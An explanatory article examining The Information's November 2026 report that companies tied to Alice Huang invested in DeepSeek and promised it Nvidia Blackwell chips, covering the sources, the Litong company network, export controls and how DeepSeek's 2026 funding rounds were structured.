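# The report that firms linked to Alice Huang invested in DeepSeek and promised it Nvidia Blackwell chips

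## What did the report say, and on what evidence?

On November 12, 2026, The Information, a subscription news site that covers the technology industry, reported that a network of companies with ties to the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang had recently invested in DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). *Alice Huang's Companies Invested in DeepSeek, Promising Nvidia Chips* cited three unnamed people "with direct knowledge of the matter". It said the companies wanted closer ties with DeepSeek and wanted to supply it with Blackwell chips, AI processors from the American company Nvidia. Shipping these chips to China requires a licence from the US government.

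The November 12 story brought a new party into an existing controversy over Nvidia's dealings with Alice Huang. Two days earlier, the same outlet's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang…* had reported that she and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had known each other since at least 2023, and that their rapport had eased the shipment of at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Jensen Huang later told a Senate hearing that Nvidia had complied with US export rules, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (December 2026).

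### The companies, the people and the chips

Nvidia designs the chips that developers use to train and run many of the world's large AI models. The Information's summary of the DeepSeek story calls Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang the company's former chief executive because he resigned that same day. He returned to the post before the end of the month.

Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia data centre chips that followed Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. Until recently, Blackwell chips were Nvidia's most powerful for data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic use them to train their most advanced models, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). US export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers, have covered Blackwell shipments to China from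 the start. President Donald Trump has said that he does not want the chips to go there, at least for now.

DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, still controls it. In early 2025 it shook stock markets with models that rivalled some of the best American ones but took far less computing power to develop. That success added to worries in Washington that China could catch up in AI despite the limits on chip sales, according to a Reuters story that The Standard published as *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. DeepSeek first took money from outside investors in 2026, in two rounds. The second, in the autumn, valued it at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

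Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le, was an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and a large Nvidia customer. English-language readers first learned much of what they know about her from an October 2025 New York Times article, *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. It opens at a bar in Taipei in June 2024, where she stood next to Jensen Huang as he and several of Nvidia's major Asian customers toasted the AI industry. Megaspeed bought $2 billion of Nvidia technology over the following year. The newspaper also reported that US Commerce Department officials were investigating whether Megaspeed was helping Chinese companies get around the export controls.

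Press reports link Alice Huang and her family to a wider set of businesses, the Litong group. Its best-known member is Shanghai Century Litong, which has a key role in the chip trade that The Information described on November 10. DIGITIMES's *黃樂涉75億美元NVIDIA晶片交易 上海世紀利通扮關鍵角色* (2026), an account of that trade, reports that the network spans China, Singapore and Malaysia.

The Information's summary also calls Alice Huang an "alleged Chinese spy" and mentions a romantic relationship between her and Jensen Huang. The spying allegation comes from the US government, which "reportedly identified" her as a Chinese intelligence asset, the outlet wrote on November 10. Jensen Huang disputes that she is one, according to PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). The allegation is not direct evidence of whether her companies own part of DeepSeek.

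### Invested, promised, delivered

Retellings of the story tend to run together three claims that need separate evidence:

- **Invested:** companies of the Litong group put money into DeepSeek, either directly or through a fund.
- **Promised:** someone acting for the group told DeepSeek that the group would provide it with Blackwell chips, or with the use of them.
- **Delivered:** DeepSeek received such chips from the group, or began to run its software on them.

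The Information reported the investment as fact, based on the word of its three sources. The headline mentions the promise of chips, but neither the headline nor the summary mentions delivery. Presumably the group was not yet supplying DeepSeek, since the stated purpose of its investment was to become a supplier.

Any one of these claims could be true without the others. The group may have bought a stake without making a firm offer of chips, or offered chips it could not supply. DeepSeek may also have got Blackwell chips from somebody else. In December 2025, eleven months before the Alice Huang story, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips. So neither proof of the investment nor the discovery of Blackwell chips in a DeepSeek data centre would show that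 the Litong group had sent any.

### From "promising" to "access"

The story's public headline and summary describe the chips differently. The headline uses the phrase "Promising Nvidia Chips", which on a plain reading means the companies told DeepSeek they would supply them. The summary describes a motive, that the investments "were meant to forge closer ties", and presents the supply of Blackwell chips as the advantage the group wanted. A business can invest with a supply deal in mind without mentioning it to the other company, or raise it only as a possibility.

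Amir Efrati, an editor at The Information, used a broader term in a post about the story, describing a plan to supply "access" to chips. DeepSeek would have access to Blackwell chips if servers containing them were delivered to its own data centre, but also if it paid to run its software over a network on chips that another company owned and housed, possibly outside China. The second arrangement, known in the industry as compute rental, raises different legal questions from a shipment. A reader who sees only the headline will probably assume that chips would be shipped across a border, but Efrati's wording could also describe rental.

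The same inconsistency appears in an article from the following day, 台灣大紀元's *傳黃樂投資深度求索 承諾供應輝達晶片* (2026), from the Taiwanese edition of The Epoch Times. Its headline refers to a promise to supply Nvidia chips, but its introductory sentence describes companies investing "in the hope of" supplying them. The headline also names Alice Huang herself as the investor, whereas The Information described the investors as companies. Because the Epoch Times article relays The Information's story, its use of the word "promised" is not additional evidence for the claim.

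A smaller difference between the headline and the summary concerns ownership. "Alice Huang's Companies", in the headline, implies that they belong to her. The summary's "network of companies tied to" her is a weaker claim, because it would also cover firms that relatives or associates own. Who owns which companies in the Litong group is a separate question.

Based on the wording alone, the best-supported version of the promise is that the group intended to supply DeepSeek with Blackwell chips or the use of them. The group likely told DeepSeek this, given the headline. No public wording of the story includes a commitment to a quantity or a date.

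### What remains undisclosed

The summary that The Information shows to non-subscribers does not give the amount invested. The funding round was about 105.5 billion yuan, so "invested in DeepSeek" could mean that the group was a minor backer with a stake of 50 million yuan or one of the main investors with a stake of 5 billion.

The summary also does not identify the company that paid. Its use of the plural "investments" suggests either several payers or several payments. The article's subject tags include Century Litong, Tencent, Huawei and the battery maker CATL. A tag shows only that a company is part of the story, so Century Litong's tag does not establish that it was the investor.

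The timing is also vague. In mid-November, "recently" best fits the second round, which closed in October, but it could also mean the first round, in June.

The public wording doesn't specify the number of chips, the Blackwell model, the price, the date or the place. The large figures that circulate alongside the story don't describe what anyone offered DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion…* mentions 240,000 chips, but those are mostly H100s and H200s, which are Hopper chips, and the number comes from the November 10 report on the group's earlier trade.

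The summary includes no reply from DeepSeek, Nvidia, the Litong group or Alice Huang. A week after the story appeared, 刘 (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*, an article for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, that DeepSeek had still not responded on the amount raised in its second round or the details of the investment. DeepSeek has been just as silent about Tencent, so its silence about one alleged backer reveals little.

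### What three unnamed people can establish

Journalists say a source has direct knowledge when the person took part in the events or saw the documents, rather than hearing about them from a colleague. Three such sources are reasonable evidence that an investment took place, because whether money was invested is a simple fact that fund managers, lawyers and finance staff on both sides of a deal would know. It is hard to see how three of them could independently make the same mistake.

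The summary does not establish whether the sources were independent of one another. Three employees of one investment fund, for example, may confirm a fact little better than one would. The summary also doesn't indicate which side the sources were on. They could have come from the Litong group, DeepSeek, another investor, or a firm that had tried and failed to get into the round.

According to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, an article for the Chinese financial newspaper STAR Market Daily, investors wanted more of DeepSeek than was on sale, and DeepSeek vetted prospective backers. It turned down one that several fund managers had been eager to bring in. An anonymous source who lost out could have had a grudge as well as direct knowledge. Nothing indicates that this happened here, but anonymity would hide such a motive from readers.

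It is harder to establish why the Litong group invested than that it invested, because only people inside the group could know its motive at first hand. People at DeepSeek or at a fund would know what the group had told them, and a would-be investor in an oversubscribed round has a strong reason to exaggerate what it can offer. A promise of scarce chips would have been an excellent selling point whether or not the group could deliver them. In the summary, the sentence about the investment cites three people, but the sentence about its purpose cites no source. Readers will naturally assume that the same three people are the source for both, and they may be right.

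The sources may have known little about whether the group could deliver the chips. Whether it had Blackwell chips, or could get them, depends on inventories, shipping and licences, and someone who had read the whole investment agreement could still know nothing about those.

The Information's reporting on DeepSeek's second funding round counts in its favour. On October 30, in *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, it published details it had obtained of the round, including that the backers included leading Chinese technology investors and powerful state-backed institutions. Company records that became public about three weeks later fit that description. Yicai Global reported from those records that the investors include Tencent, CATL, China Mobile and China Telecom. An outlet with such access to the round is more likely than most to have found people who knew who else invested. This is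 much weaker evidence that it had access to the Litong group's plans for chips.

### Whether anyone else confirmed it

As of early December 2026, no other news organisation appears to have confirmed the investment from its own sources. The Information has issued no known correction or retraction.

Reuters and Bloomberg both investigated the same group of companies later in November. Reuters examined how firms linked to Alice Huang raised finance in China, and found AI servers and computing modules registered at a value of $270 million, according to 美南新聞's *路透社調查：黃樂關聯企業在華融資，登記AI服務器及計算模塊價值2.7億美元* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the investigation. Bloomberg reviewed loan filings and found that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Huang, The Business Times reported. These findings bear on whether the group could obtain the chips, but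 they are not evidence that it owns part of DeepSeek or that any of the hardware was for DeepSeek's use.

The Chinese company register offers a more direct but incomplete test. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) explained that outside investors in the second round hold their DeepSeek shares through a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan, without voting rights. In November the partnership registered 31 new partners. 杨 went through all of them and their percentages, which add up to practically the whole partnership. None is named Century Litong or Megaspeed.

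This rules out Century Litong or Megaspeed having joined the second round under its own name. The group may still have used a company with an unfamiliar name, or entered in the first round, which had a separate partnership. It may also have invested through one of the funds on the list, which was a common route. Some industrial companies could join only as limited partners of a fund, supplying money while the fund's manager held the place in Hangzhou Chengyan. The partnership's register shows the fund but not the people behind it.

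Such a fund can conceal who holds most of it. The investment firm Monolith raised 7.52 billion yuan for its DeepSeek fund. One backer, a listed company, had to disclose its stake in a stock exchange filing, 利通电子 (2026). The filing lists the manager's entity with 0.13 percent of the fund, the listed company with 1.26 percent, and "other investors" with the remaining 98.6 percent. Reporters have since identified more of the backers, including 13 listed companies, but private companies have no such duty to disclose their stakes.

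The listed company in the same filing, Jiangsu Litong Electronics, could be mistaken for part of the Litong group in a records search because it writes "Litong" with the same two Chinese characters as Century Litong. It put 95 million yuan into the fund, and it runs a computing business. On November 18 it told investors that all its computing resources came through lawful commercial channels, according to 东方财富网's *利通电子：公司算力资源均通过合法合规商业渠道获取* (2026). No known evidence connects Jiangsu Litong Electronics with Alice Huang, and its 95 million yuan does not confirm the investment that The Information reported.

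## Who is Alice Huang, and what are the Litong companies?

Jiangsu Litong Electronics is connected to the Litong group because it owns Century Litong. The manufacturer, whose English name is Jiangsu Lettall Electronic, invested in Century Litong in 2023 and owned all of it by mid-2024, according to Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026). The statement in the previous section that no known evidence connects the manufacturer with Alice Huang is therefore wrong, and its 95 million yuan investment in Monolith's DeepSeek fund should be re-examined.

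That money is the only publicly documented link between a company associated with the group and DeepSeek's shares. At the second round's valuation, 95 million yuan would buy about 0.015 percent of DeepSeek. It may be part of what The Information's three sources were describing, since Century Litong is among the article's tags and rents out AI servers. But The Information described "investments" by a network of companies, and a backer with 1.26 percent of a fund would not normally have much contact with the company the fund invests in. No known record shows Alice Huang holding shares in the manufacturer, and whether it counts as one of "her" companies depends on how the rest of the group is connected.

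### From private funds to data centres

Alice Huang worked in finance before moving into computing. The fullest account of her career is *康伟与黄乐的算力帝国崩塌* (December 2026) by Caixin, a Chinese business publication that obtained hundreds of company documents and interviewed people involved in the businesses. It reports that she was born in the early 1980s to a family of ordinary state-enterprise workers in Xiangtan, Hunan province, and studied media management at Hong Kong Baptist University. She worked briefly in television and held junior jobs at HSBC's private bank and the brokerage CITIC Securities. Around 2015 she joined Hexi Investment, a private fund manager in Shanghai, as deputy general manager and executive director.

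Kang Wei founded Hexi in 2010. By then he was well known in Chinese finance, having led strategy research at a large brokerage and run a mutual fund company in his early thirties. Reuters calls him Alice Huang's husband, but Caixin cites accounts that the two never legally married.

Hexi's earlier deals help explain why the group is hard to trace. In *Alice Huang's Rise*, Zhou (2026) writes that the firm raised more than 1.8 billion yuan in 2014 and 2015 to trade the shares of one listed company through several funds and brokerage accounts. Together the accounts held as much as 8.3 percent of the company. Chinese law requires disclosure at 5 percent, and the securities regulator found that Hexi had not disclosed the holding. Zhou writes that the same investors, affiliates and partnerships were behind many of Hexi's deals. Two of the companies in those deals, the gaming businesses Century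 Huatong and 7Road, later took part in the group's computing ventures.

### Who controls Megaspeed?

Megaspeed was originally 7Road's overseas subsidiary. In March 2023, 7Road transferred all the shares to Huang Le Limited, which Alice Huang controlled. The subsidiary took the name Megaspeed, and she became its managing director. About eight months later, the shares moved to Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company with registered capital of only S$50,000. Swiftdata's sole shareholder and director was a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong.

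In *The Megaspeed Mystery*, Cheong and Lim (2025) report that they tried to find Tan for The Straits Times but could not. The address of another company he owned led them to a co-working space, where a receptionist had no record of the company.

On paper, Alice Huang's ownership of Megaspeed ended in 2023. But when Singapore police investigated her in 2025, they regarded her as the head of the company and its board, and as one of several people who controlled it, according to *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026). People familiar with the company told Caixin that Tan only signed documents and that Kang ran the business, although none of the companies' papers listed Kang as a director or legal representative. They said Alice Huang handled personnel, administration and contact with Jensen Huang.

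Caixin reports that most of Megaspeed's operating staff were in China and had employment contracts with "Longteng" and "Shuoyao" companies that Kang controlled. Shared staff suggest that the same people managed the Singapore and Shanghai businesses, so they are better evidence than a shared name that the companies operated as a group. A former employee told Caixin that large sums would arrive, stay briefly and move on to other accounts, and that the companies signed some contracts afterwards to justify the transfers.

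Megaspeed says that Alice Huang left the company on August 30, 2025 and has had no role there since. In February 2025, Singapore began investigating possible false declarations in server purchases, according to its Ministry of Home Affairs in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Koh (2026) reported in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* that the authorities found insufficient evidence of offences by her and said they had received limited information from abroad. But they concluded that she had knowingly given police inaccurate information to play down her role. She left Singapore on February 26, 2026 and is not allowed to return. The investigation into Megaspeed and six other people continues.

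According to Caixin, by December 2026 Kang was in custody over another case and the pair had lost control of Megaspeed and the related computing businesses in China. They lost control after a fight over company seals. Whoever holds a Chinese company's seal can usually sign for it. People told Caixin that Alice Huang had gone back to Hexi's office in Shanghai and was brokering equity investments. If she had already lost control of the companies when DeepSeek was raising money, she could still have helped arrange an investment, but she would have had little power to commit their servers.

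### The companies in China

Two sets of companies use the name Longteng. Century Huatong now wholly controls Shanghai Century Longteng, which set up Century Litong as a subsidiary in 2023. Reuters found that a Shanghai state-backed fund and an investment company linked to Kang and Alice Huang's sister, Huang Yu, previously held stakes in Century Longteng. Alice Huang's documented tie to Century Litong is therefore through relatives and a former parent company.

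Alice Huang has closer ties to Longteng Zhisuan. She founded it as an investment consultancy and transferred her shares to Huang Yu in 2017, according to the columnist 李丹 (2026) in *黄乐，和她在国内的千亿算力局*. Unnamed people say that Alice Huang kept control. In September 2025, the company took its present name, roughly "Longteng Intelligent Computing", and changed its registered business to data and cloud services.

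| Company | Business | Owner on record | Tie to Alice Huang | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Century Litong | Rents out AI servers in China | Jiangsu Litong Electronics | Relatives' past interest in its former parent | Reuters |
| Century Longteng | Develops data centres with local governments | Century Huatong | Relatives' past shareholding | Reuters |
| Century Huatong | Video games, later data centres | Tencent holds about 10 percent | Family links and past deals with Hexi | Reuters, Zhou |
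| Megaspeed | Rented Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia to clients | Swiftdata, owned by Tan Yong Pong | Past shareholding and posts; reported control | Caixin |
| Longteng Zhisuan | Holds computing businesses | Huang Yu received Alice Huang's shares in 2017 | Founder; sister; reported control | 李丹 |
| Wuhu Century Longteng | Data centre park in Wuhu | Longteng Zhisuan, indirectly | Through her sister | 李丹 |
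| Shanghai Shuoyao | Management software | Longteng Zhisuan, about 75 percent | Through her sister; staff shared with Megaspeed | 李丹, Caixin |
| Shanghai Kezhan | Equipment for server rooms | Skyvault, through another company | Reported shareholding through NeXPower Japan | 李丹 |

Of these businesses, only Shanghai Kezhan is linked to Alice Huang herself through reported current shareholdings. 李丹 writes that her Japanese company, NeXPower Japan, set up Skyvault in Shanghai in 2025, and that Skyvault then acquired Kezhan's parent. The others are called "Alice Huang's companies" because of family interests, past ownership or unnamed people's accounts of who controls them.

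李丹 also describes how Shuoyao and Kezhan made money from the group's data centre projects. Shuoyao sold software to Kezhan at a high price, and Kezhan bundled it with servers and sold both to the data centre parks at a further markup. Local governments and financial institutions paid most of the bill. According to 李丹, Shanghai officials suspected that the companies were trading mainly to generate invoices, and the companies did not give a convincing explanation at the time.

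The projects are large. Local governments announced investments of 32.6 billion yuan in Wuhu, 35 billion in Liangshan and 6 billion in Yancheng. These totals are a poor guide to how much money the group had available to invest in DeepSeek. In Liangshan, for example, Century Longteng owns 10 percent of the project company and local state investors own the other 90 percent.

Some other companies in the press coverage are tied to Megaspeed only through trade. Caixin reports that Aperia Group, a Singapore data company, did a lot of business with Megaspeed. Singapore has charged three Aperia officers and the controller of another firm, Luxuriate Your Life, with fraud, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026). People familiar with Megaspeed told Caixin that the controller of Luxuriate Your Life handled Megaspeed's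 logistics as an outside partner.

### Nvidia's partners, Tencent and Alibaba

Reuters reports that Century Litong is an Nvidia "preferred" cloud partner. Preferred is a tier in Nvidia's partner programme, which gives cloud companies recognised standing with Nvidia and customers. Partner status does not replace a US export licence.

Megaspeed also had cloud partner status. Caixin dates the approval to November 14, 2023, about eight months after the company took its new name, while Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) puts it within four days of Megaspeed's creation. The two may be counting from different events. Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Caixin's *黄乐的算力生意 从75美元到29亿美元再到千亿* (2026) reported that Megaspeed's product range included the GB200 NVL72, a Blackwell server rack. iNews24's *메가스피드 "앨리스 황과 현재 무관…"*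 (2026) reported that the company's assets grew 90-fold between the end of 2023 and 2024, to $3 billion.

The Tencent stake mentioned in press reports is a holding of roughly 10 percent in Century Huatong. It gives Tencent an indirect interest in Century Longteng, but not in Megaspeed or Century Litong, which now belongs to Jiangsu Litong Electronics. Tencent told Reuters that it invested in Century Huatong for its gaming business. It also said it had never had a commercial relationship with Megaspeed or its subsidiaries, and had never owned or operated the Shanghai data centre project where, according to records, some of Century Litong's servers are located. Tencent has also invested in DeepSeek in its own name, so that investment is not a sign that the Litong group invested.

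Alibaba's connection was much more direct. Megaspeed set out to serve Chinese demand for computing that US export controls had pushed abroad, people familiar with it told Caixin. Company documents lay out the steps:

1. A Chinese cloud company settled the type, price and number of chips with Nvidia.
2. It signed a lease with Megaspeed that guaranteed a minimum payment.
3. Megaspeed bought the chips from Nvidia, on the terms already settled.
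4. Megaspeed installed the servers in a data centre and ran them for the client.

The main client was Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. At the start of the project in 2024, Apex paid more than $2 billion in advance for about 5,000 servers, according to Caixin. By mid-2025 it had ordered eight batches of computing capacity. The last two, due in late 2025 and early 2026, made up about 70 percent of the total.

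According to China Money Network's *Nvidia Chip Pitch Tied to China Scrutiny as Alice Huang Cited Alibaba* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Alibaba had lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries in 2024, and that people familiar with Megaspeed called Alibaba its largest client. The loans and the advance payments may be the same money, because paying a supplier early in effect gives it credit.

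This was compute rental on a very large scale, and DeepSeek could have got "access" to Blackwell chips in the same way. But the business model depended on a client that could advance billions of dollars and on Nvidia's willingness to sell. Nvidia says it cut off Megaspeed in 2025.

### The data centre pitch of early 2025

In early 2025, before that break became public, Alice Huang and Kang tried to raise money for a data centre in Southeast Asia worth hundreds of millions of dollars. China Money Network reported that two investors the pair approached had described the pitch to the Financial Times. The main selling point was access to Nvidia's chips, and the pair said getting them would not be a problem. One investor familiar with the discussions said the pair named Alibaba as a client.

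In 2025 Alice Huang and Kang wanted investors to pay for a data centre, and used the promise of chips and a well-known client to make the project look safe. The group reportedly promised chips to DeepSeek too, but in that case it invested its own money in the hope of gaining a client.

The earlier pitch makes the DeepSeek story more believable because it shows that the pair had already claimed they could provide chip access when others could not. It doesn't confirm that they made DeepSeek the same offer, and it is little evidence of whether such an offer was still realistic in autumn 2026. In early 2025 they could point to Megaspeed's large purchases from Nvidia and its contracts with Alibaba. Eighteen months later Megaspeed had lost its supplier, and the group had good reason to look for another client because it had relied so heavily on one.

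### The network's backers and customers

Two newspaper investigations in late November looked at who had financed and used the wider network. On November 21 the Financial Times linked Alice Huang to wealthy figures in the gaming industry, to several hundred shell companies and to a Cambodian group accused of organised crime. Its report drew on hundreds of filings and more than a dozen sources. *Alice Huang chip network* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the newspaper's account of how the network began, which starts with Inspur, a Chinese server maker and major Nvidia partner.

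The US government added Inspur to its trade blacklist in March 2023 but left off a part-owned American subsidiary, which took the name Aivres and kept trading with Nvidia. Some of Inspur's Chinese clients then turned to Century Huatong. People familiar with the plan told the newspaper that it was to use an offshore shell company presented as a "neocloud", a cloud company that specialises in AI chips. The newspaper reported that companies in the network made billions moving Nvidia chips into China, though they did not necessarily know about the whole arrangement.

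That qualification matters for assigning responsibility, because a company could have sold, financed or housed servers without knowing where they came from or who would use them. According to *FT Ties Alice Huang to $7.5 Billion Nvidia Chip Smuggling Network* (Faisal, 2026), no charges against Huang have been reported.

The New York Times had reported a day earlier that $3.6 billion of Chinese state money went to companies tied to her family, and that companies linked to the family had ties to suppliers of China's military. Companies with that much state backing could plausibly have afforded a stake in DeepSeek, though the money could also have been committed to data centre projects. If the military ties are real, they would make it harder to get US approval to sell chips to these companies, but they are not evidence that DeepSeek's computing was meant for military use.

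Stanciuc's outlet, The Next Web, had not independently verified either newspaper's findings. Nvidia concluded that Aivres met its compliance and export control requirements, according to the Financial Times. Beijing calls the separate allegation that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence a smear.

Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing since before these investigations appeared. In December 2025 it said inspections by the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit chip transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). In November 2026 the company said the media allegations lacked verifiable evidence and that it had hired outside lawyers to examine them. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist eight days later, on November 23.

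## How did DeepSeek's second funding round work, and what would an investor get?

DeepSeek sold shares to outsiders twice in 2026, both times on terms that left control with its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Nearly all the outside investors put their money into partnerships that Liang runs, and the partnerships own the DeepSeek shares. The investors share in any gain but have no vote. If the Litong group did invest, it would have had no formal say over whose chips DeepSeek uses.

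### The first round

In June 2026, DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan. Liang supplied some 20 billion, Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, according to 郑. The state-backed National AI Industry Investment Fund paid about 980 million yuan and became a direct shareholder. The other outside investors invested through a partnership, Hangzhou Chengli, and got no votes. They also agreed not to sell for five years, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek融资中最低调的一笔钱，16.5亿元，来自一桌浙江实业家*.

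Press reports disagree about DeepSeek's value after this round. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, cites a source who put it at about 400 billion yuan, while 刘 puts it at around 330 billion. The best evidence is a disclosure by Korrun, a listed company, that 40 million yuan invested through a Monolith fund had bought it 0.0114 percent of DeepSeek, according to 东方财富网's *开润股份：子公司间接投资DeepSeek 穿透持股比例为0.0114%* (2026). That implies a value of about 351 billion yuan.

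Hangzhou Chengli's stake supports the same figure. 韦 (2026), in *梁文锋攒了一个老乡局*, puts the stake at about 8.52 percent, which would be worth 29.9 billion yuan at a valuation of 351 billion. That is almost exactly what remains of the 51 billion after subtracting Liang's money and the national fund's.

One investor told the business magazine Caijing that investors had wanted to put more than 100 billion yuan into the first round. Investors DeepSeek had turned away were therefore already waiting when it began a second sale a few weeks later.

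### The pause and the restart

The second round began in mid-July. DeepSeek wanted to raise at least 10 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion yuan, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. Before the end of the month, it told some prospective investors that they would not be signing agreements in the coming days as they had expected.

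People familiar with the matter told Fan and Li that the pause was partly due to Liang's frustration with online reports of what he had told investors in the first round. A widely shared transcript, which Bloomberg had not verified, quoted him discussing China's reliance on Nvidia chips and its lag behind the United States in AI.

Fan and Li's story appeared on July 25, and by August 4 Caijing was reporting that the paused round had resumed, with a target of 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion before the new money. Zhang (2026), in *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion*, relays Caijing's account that DeepSeek and its investors hoped to proceed quietly this time. DeepSeek then raised the target twice, to about 100 billion yuan and then to about 105.5 billion. 钛媒体 attributes the increase mainly to the rising price of high-end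 chips.

Tencent and CATL each put in 10 billion yuan. State-backed investors supplied about 27 percent of the money, compared with about 2 percent in June.

### Why the reported totals differ

Articles about the round give different totals because they measure different things. Early targets were 10 billion and 50 billion yuan, while totals above 150 billion combine both rounds. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) gives a range of 100 to 105.5 billion, citing people who knew about the deal.

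The company register lists a much smaller figure, 3.44 billion yuan, for the contributions to Hangzhou Chengyan, the partnership for the second round. This is a nominal amount, not what investors paid. It is almost exactly a thousand times the partnership's share of DeepSeek's registered capital, the nominal sum that Chinese companies use to calculate shareholdings.

The register does not give the share price, but it can be used to check the reported total. Tencent holds 9.5653 percent of Hangzhou Chengyan. If Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for that stake, all the partners together paid about 104.5 billion. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3.471 million yuan, and Hangzhou Chengyan took 3.439 million of that, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). If whoever took the rest paid the same price, the round totals 105.5 billion yuan, which matches the reported total.

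The rest, worth about 1 billion yuan, presumably went to an existing shareholder, since Hangzhou Chengyan was the only new one. If a Litong company had bought shares directly in the second round, it would have appeared as a new shareholder too.

The same arithmetic gives a valuation of about 605.5 billion yuan after the round, slightly below the reported 615.5 billion. Adding the money raised to the August valuation also gives 605.5 billion. Either the reported figure contains a small error or one of the other published numbers is rounded. The gap is under 2 percent, too small to change what any investor's stake is worth in practice.

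### From the investor to DeepSeek

An investment in the second round passes through these steps:

1. The investor pays money into Hangzhou Chengyan and becomes a limited partner, with no role in running it.
2. Hangzhou Chengce, a company 99 percent owned by Liang, manages the partnership. Its own share of the contributions is only 0.0001 percent.
3. Hangzhou Chengyan owns 17.265 percent of DeepSeek's operating company.

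Investing through a fund adds at least one more layer.

If a Litong company had invested 1 billion yuan, it would own about 0.96 percent of Hangzhou Chengyan and, through it, about 0.16 percent of DeepSeek, with no votes. The social media company Xiaohongshu and an arm of the carmaker Geely each hold 0.9565 percent of the partnership, so each appears to have invested about that much.

Liang directly and indirectly held about 67.42 percent of DeepSeek after the round, according to IT之家. Even if the outside investors had votes and all voted together, they could not outvote him.

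### The 31 partners

DeepSeek's register entry changed on November 17, and reporters noticed two days later. 杨 gives the share of each of the 31 new partners. The amounts in the table are calculated from those shares, assuming Tencent paid 10 billion yuan. Most are round numbers, which suggests the assumption is right.

| Partners | Share of Hangzhou Chengyan | Approximate investment |
|---|---|---|
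| Tencent | 9.57% | 10 billion yuan |
| CATL, through three funds | 9.57% in total | 10 billion in total |
| China Mobile; CITIC Securities | 7.65% each | 8 billion each |
| Monolith's fund | 7.17% | 7.5 billion |
| A vehicle linked to China Life's investment arm | 4.78% | 5 billion |
| Funds of CPE, Loyal Valley, Boyu, Shixiang, IDG and Shixi | About 3.3% each | 3.5 billion each |
| China Telecom; Vivo; Midea; Meituan's investment arm; funds of Gaorong and Legend | 2.87% each | 3 billion each |
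| Luxshare | 2.77% | 2.9 billion |
| NetEase | 2.39% | 2.5 billion |
| A fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC | 1.60% | 1.7 billion |
| GigaDevice; a Ctrip affiliate; funds of Hengdian, Hongzhuo and CICC with Hebei Steel | 1.43% each | 1.5 billion each |
| Xiaohongshu; Geely | 0.96% each | 1 billion each |
| An arm of the investment bank CICC | 0.48% | 0.5 billion |

Century Litong, Megaspeed and five other Litong companies (Century Longteng, Century Huatong, Longteng Zhisuan, Shuoyao and Kezhan) are missing from the list, as is Alice Huang's former employer, Hexi.

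The smallest partner on the list, one of CATL's three funds, put in about 200 million yuan, so even a fairly small investment made openly would appear there. An indirect investment would be harder to spot, because 14 of the 31 partners are funds or similar vehicles in which investment managers invest other people's money. Together they hold about 44 percent of Hangzhou Chengyan, or about 46 billion yuan.

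### Investors behind the funds

Hengdian's fund shows how an indirect stake works. Hengdian, an industrial group best known for its film studios, is based in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province. Its fund raised 1.65 billion yuan from 16 partners, most of them Zhejiang industrialists, and obtained a stake in DeepSeek worth about 1.5 billion yuan, 钛媒体 reports. The kitchen appliance maker Robam committed 110 million yuan, or 6.67 percent of the fund. That works out to about 0.0165 percent of DeepSeek, but Robam would not appear in a search of Hangzhou Chengyan's partners.

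Names like Robam's become public mainly because listed companies must disclose their investments. In October, the surveillance equipment maker Dahua announced that it was putting 500 million yuan into Loyal Valley's fund. The announcement also listed the fund's other backers, including Hongshang, the holding company of a famously private mining billionaire, whose 300 million yuan commitment might otherwise have stayed unknown. 金融界's *出资12亿，“钼爷”于泳也要投DeepSeek?* (2026) reports the disclosure and infers from the fund's manager and its focus on AI that the money was probably for DeepSeek.

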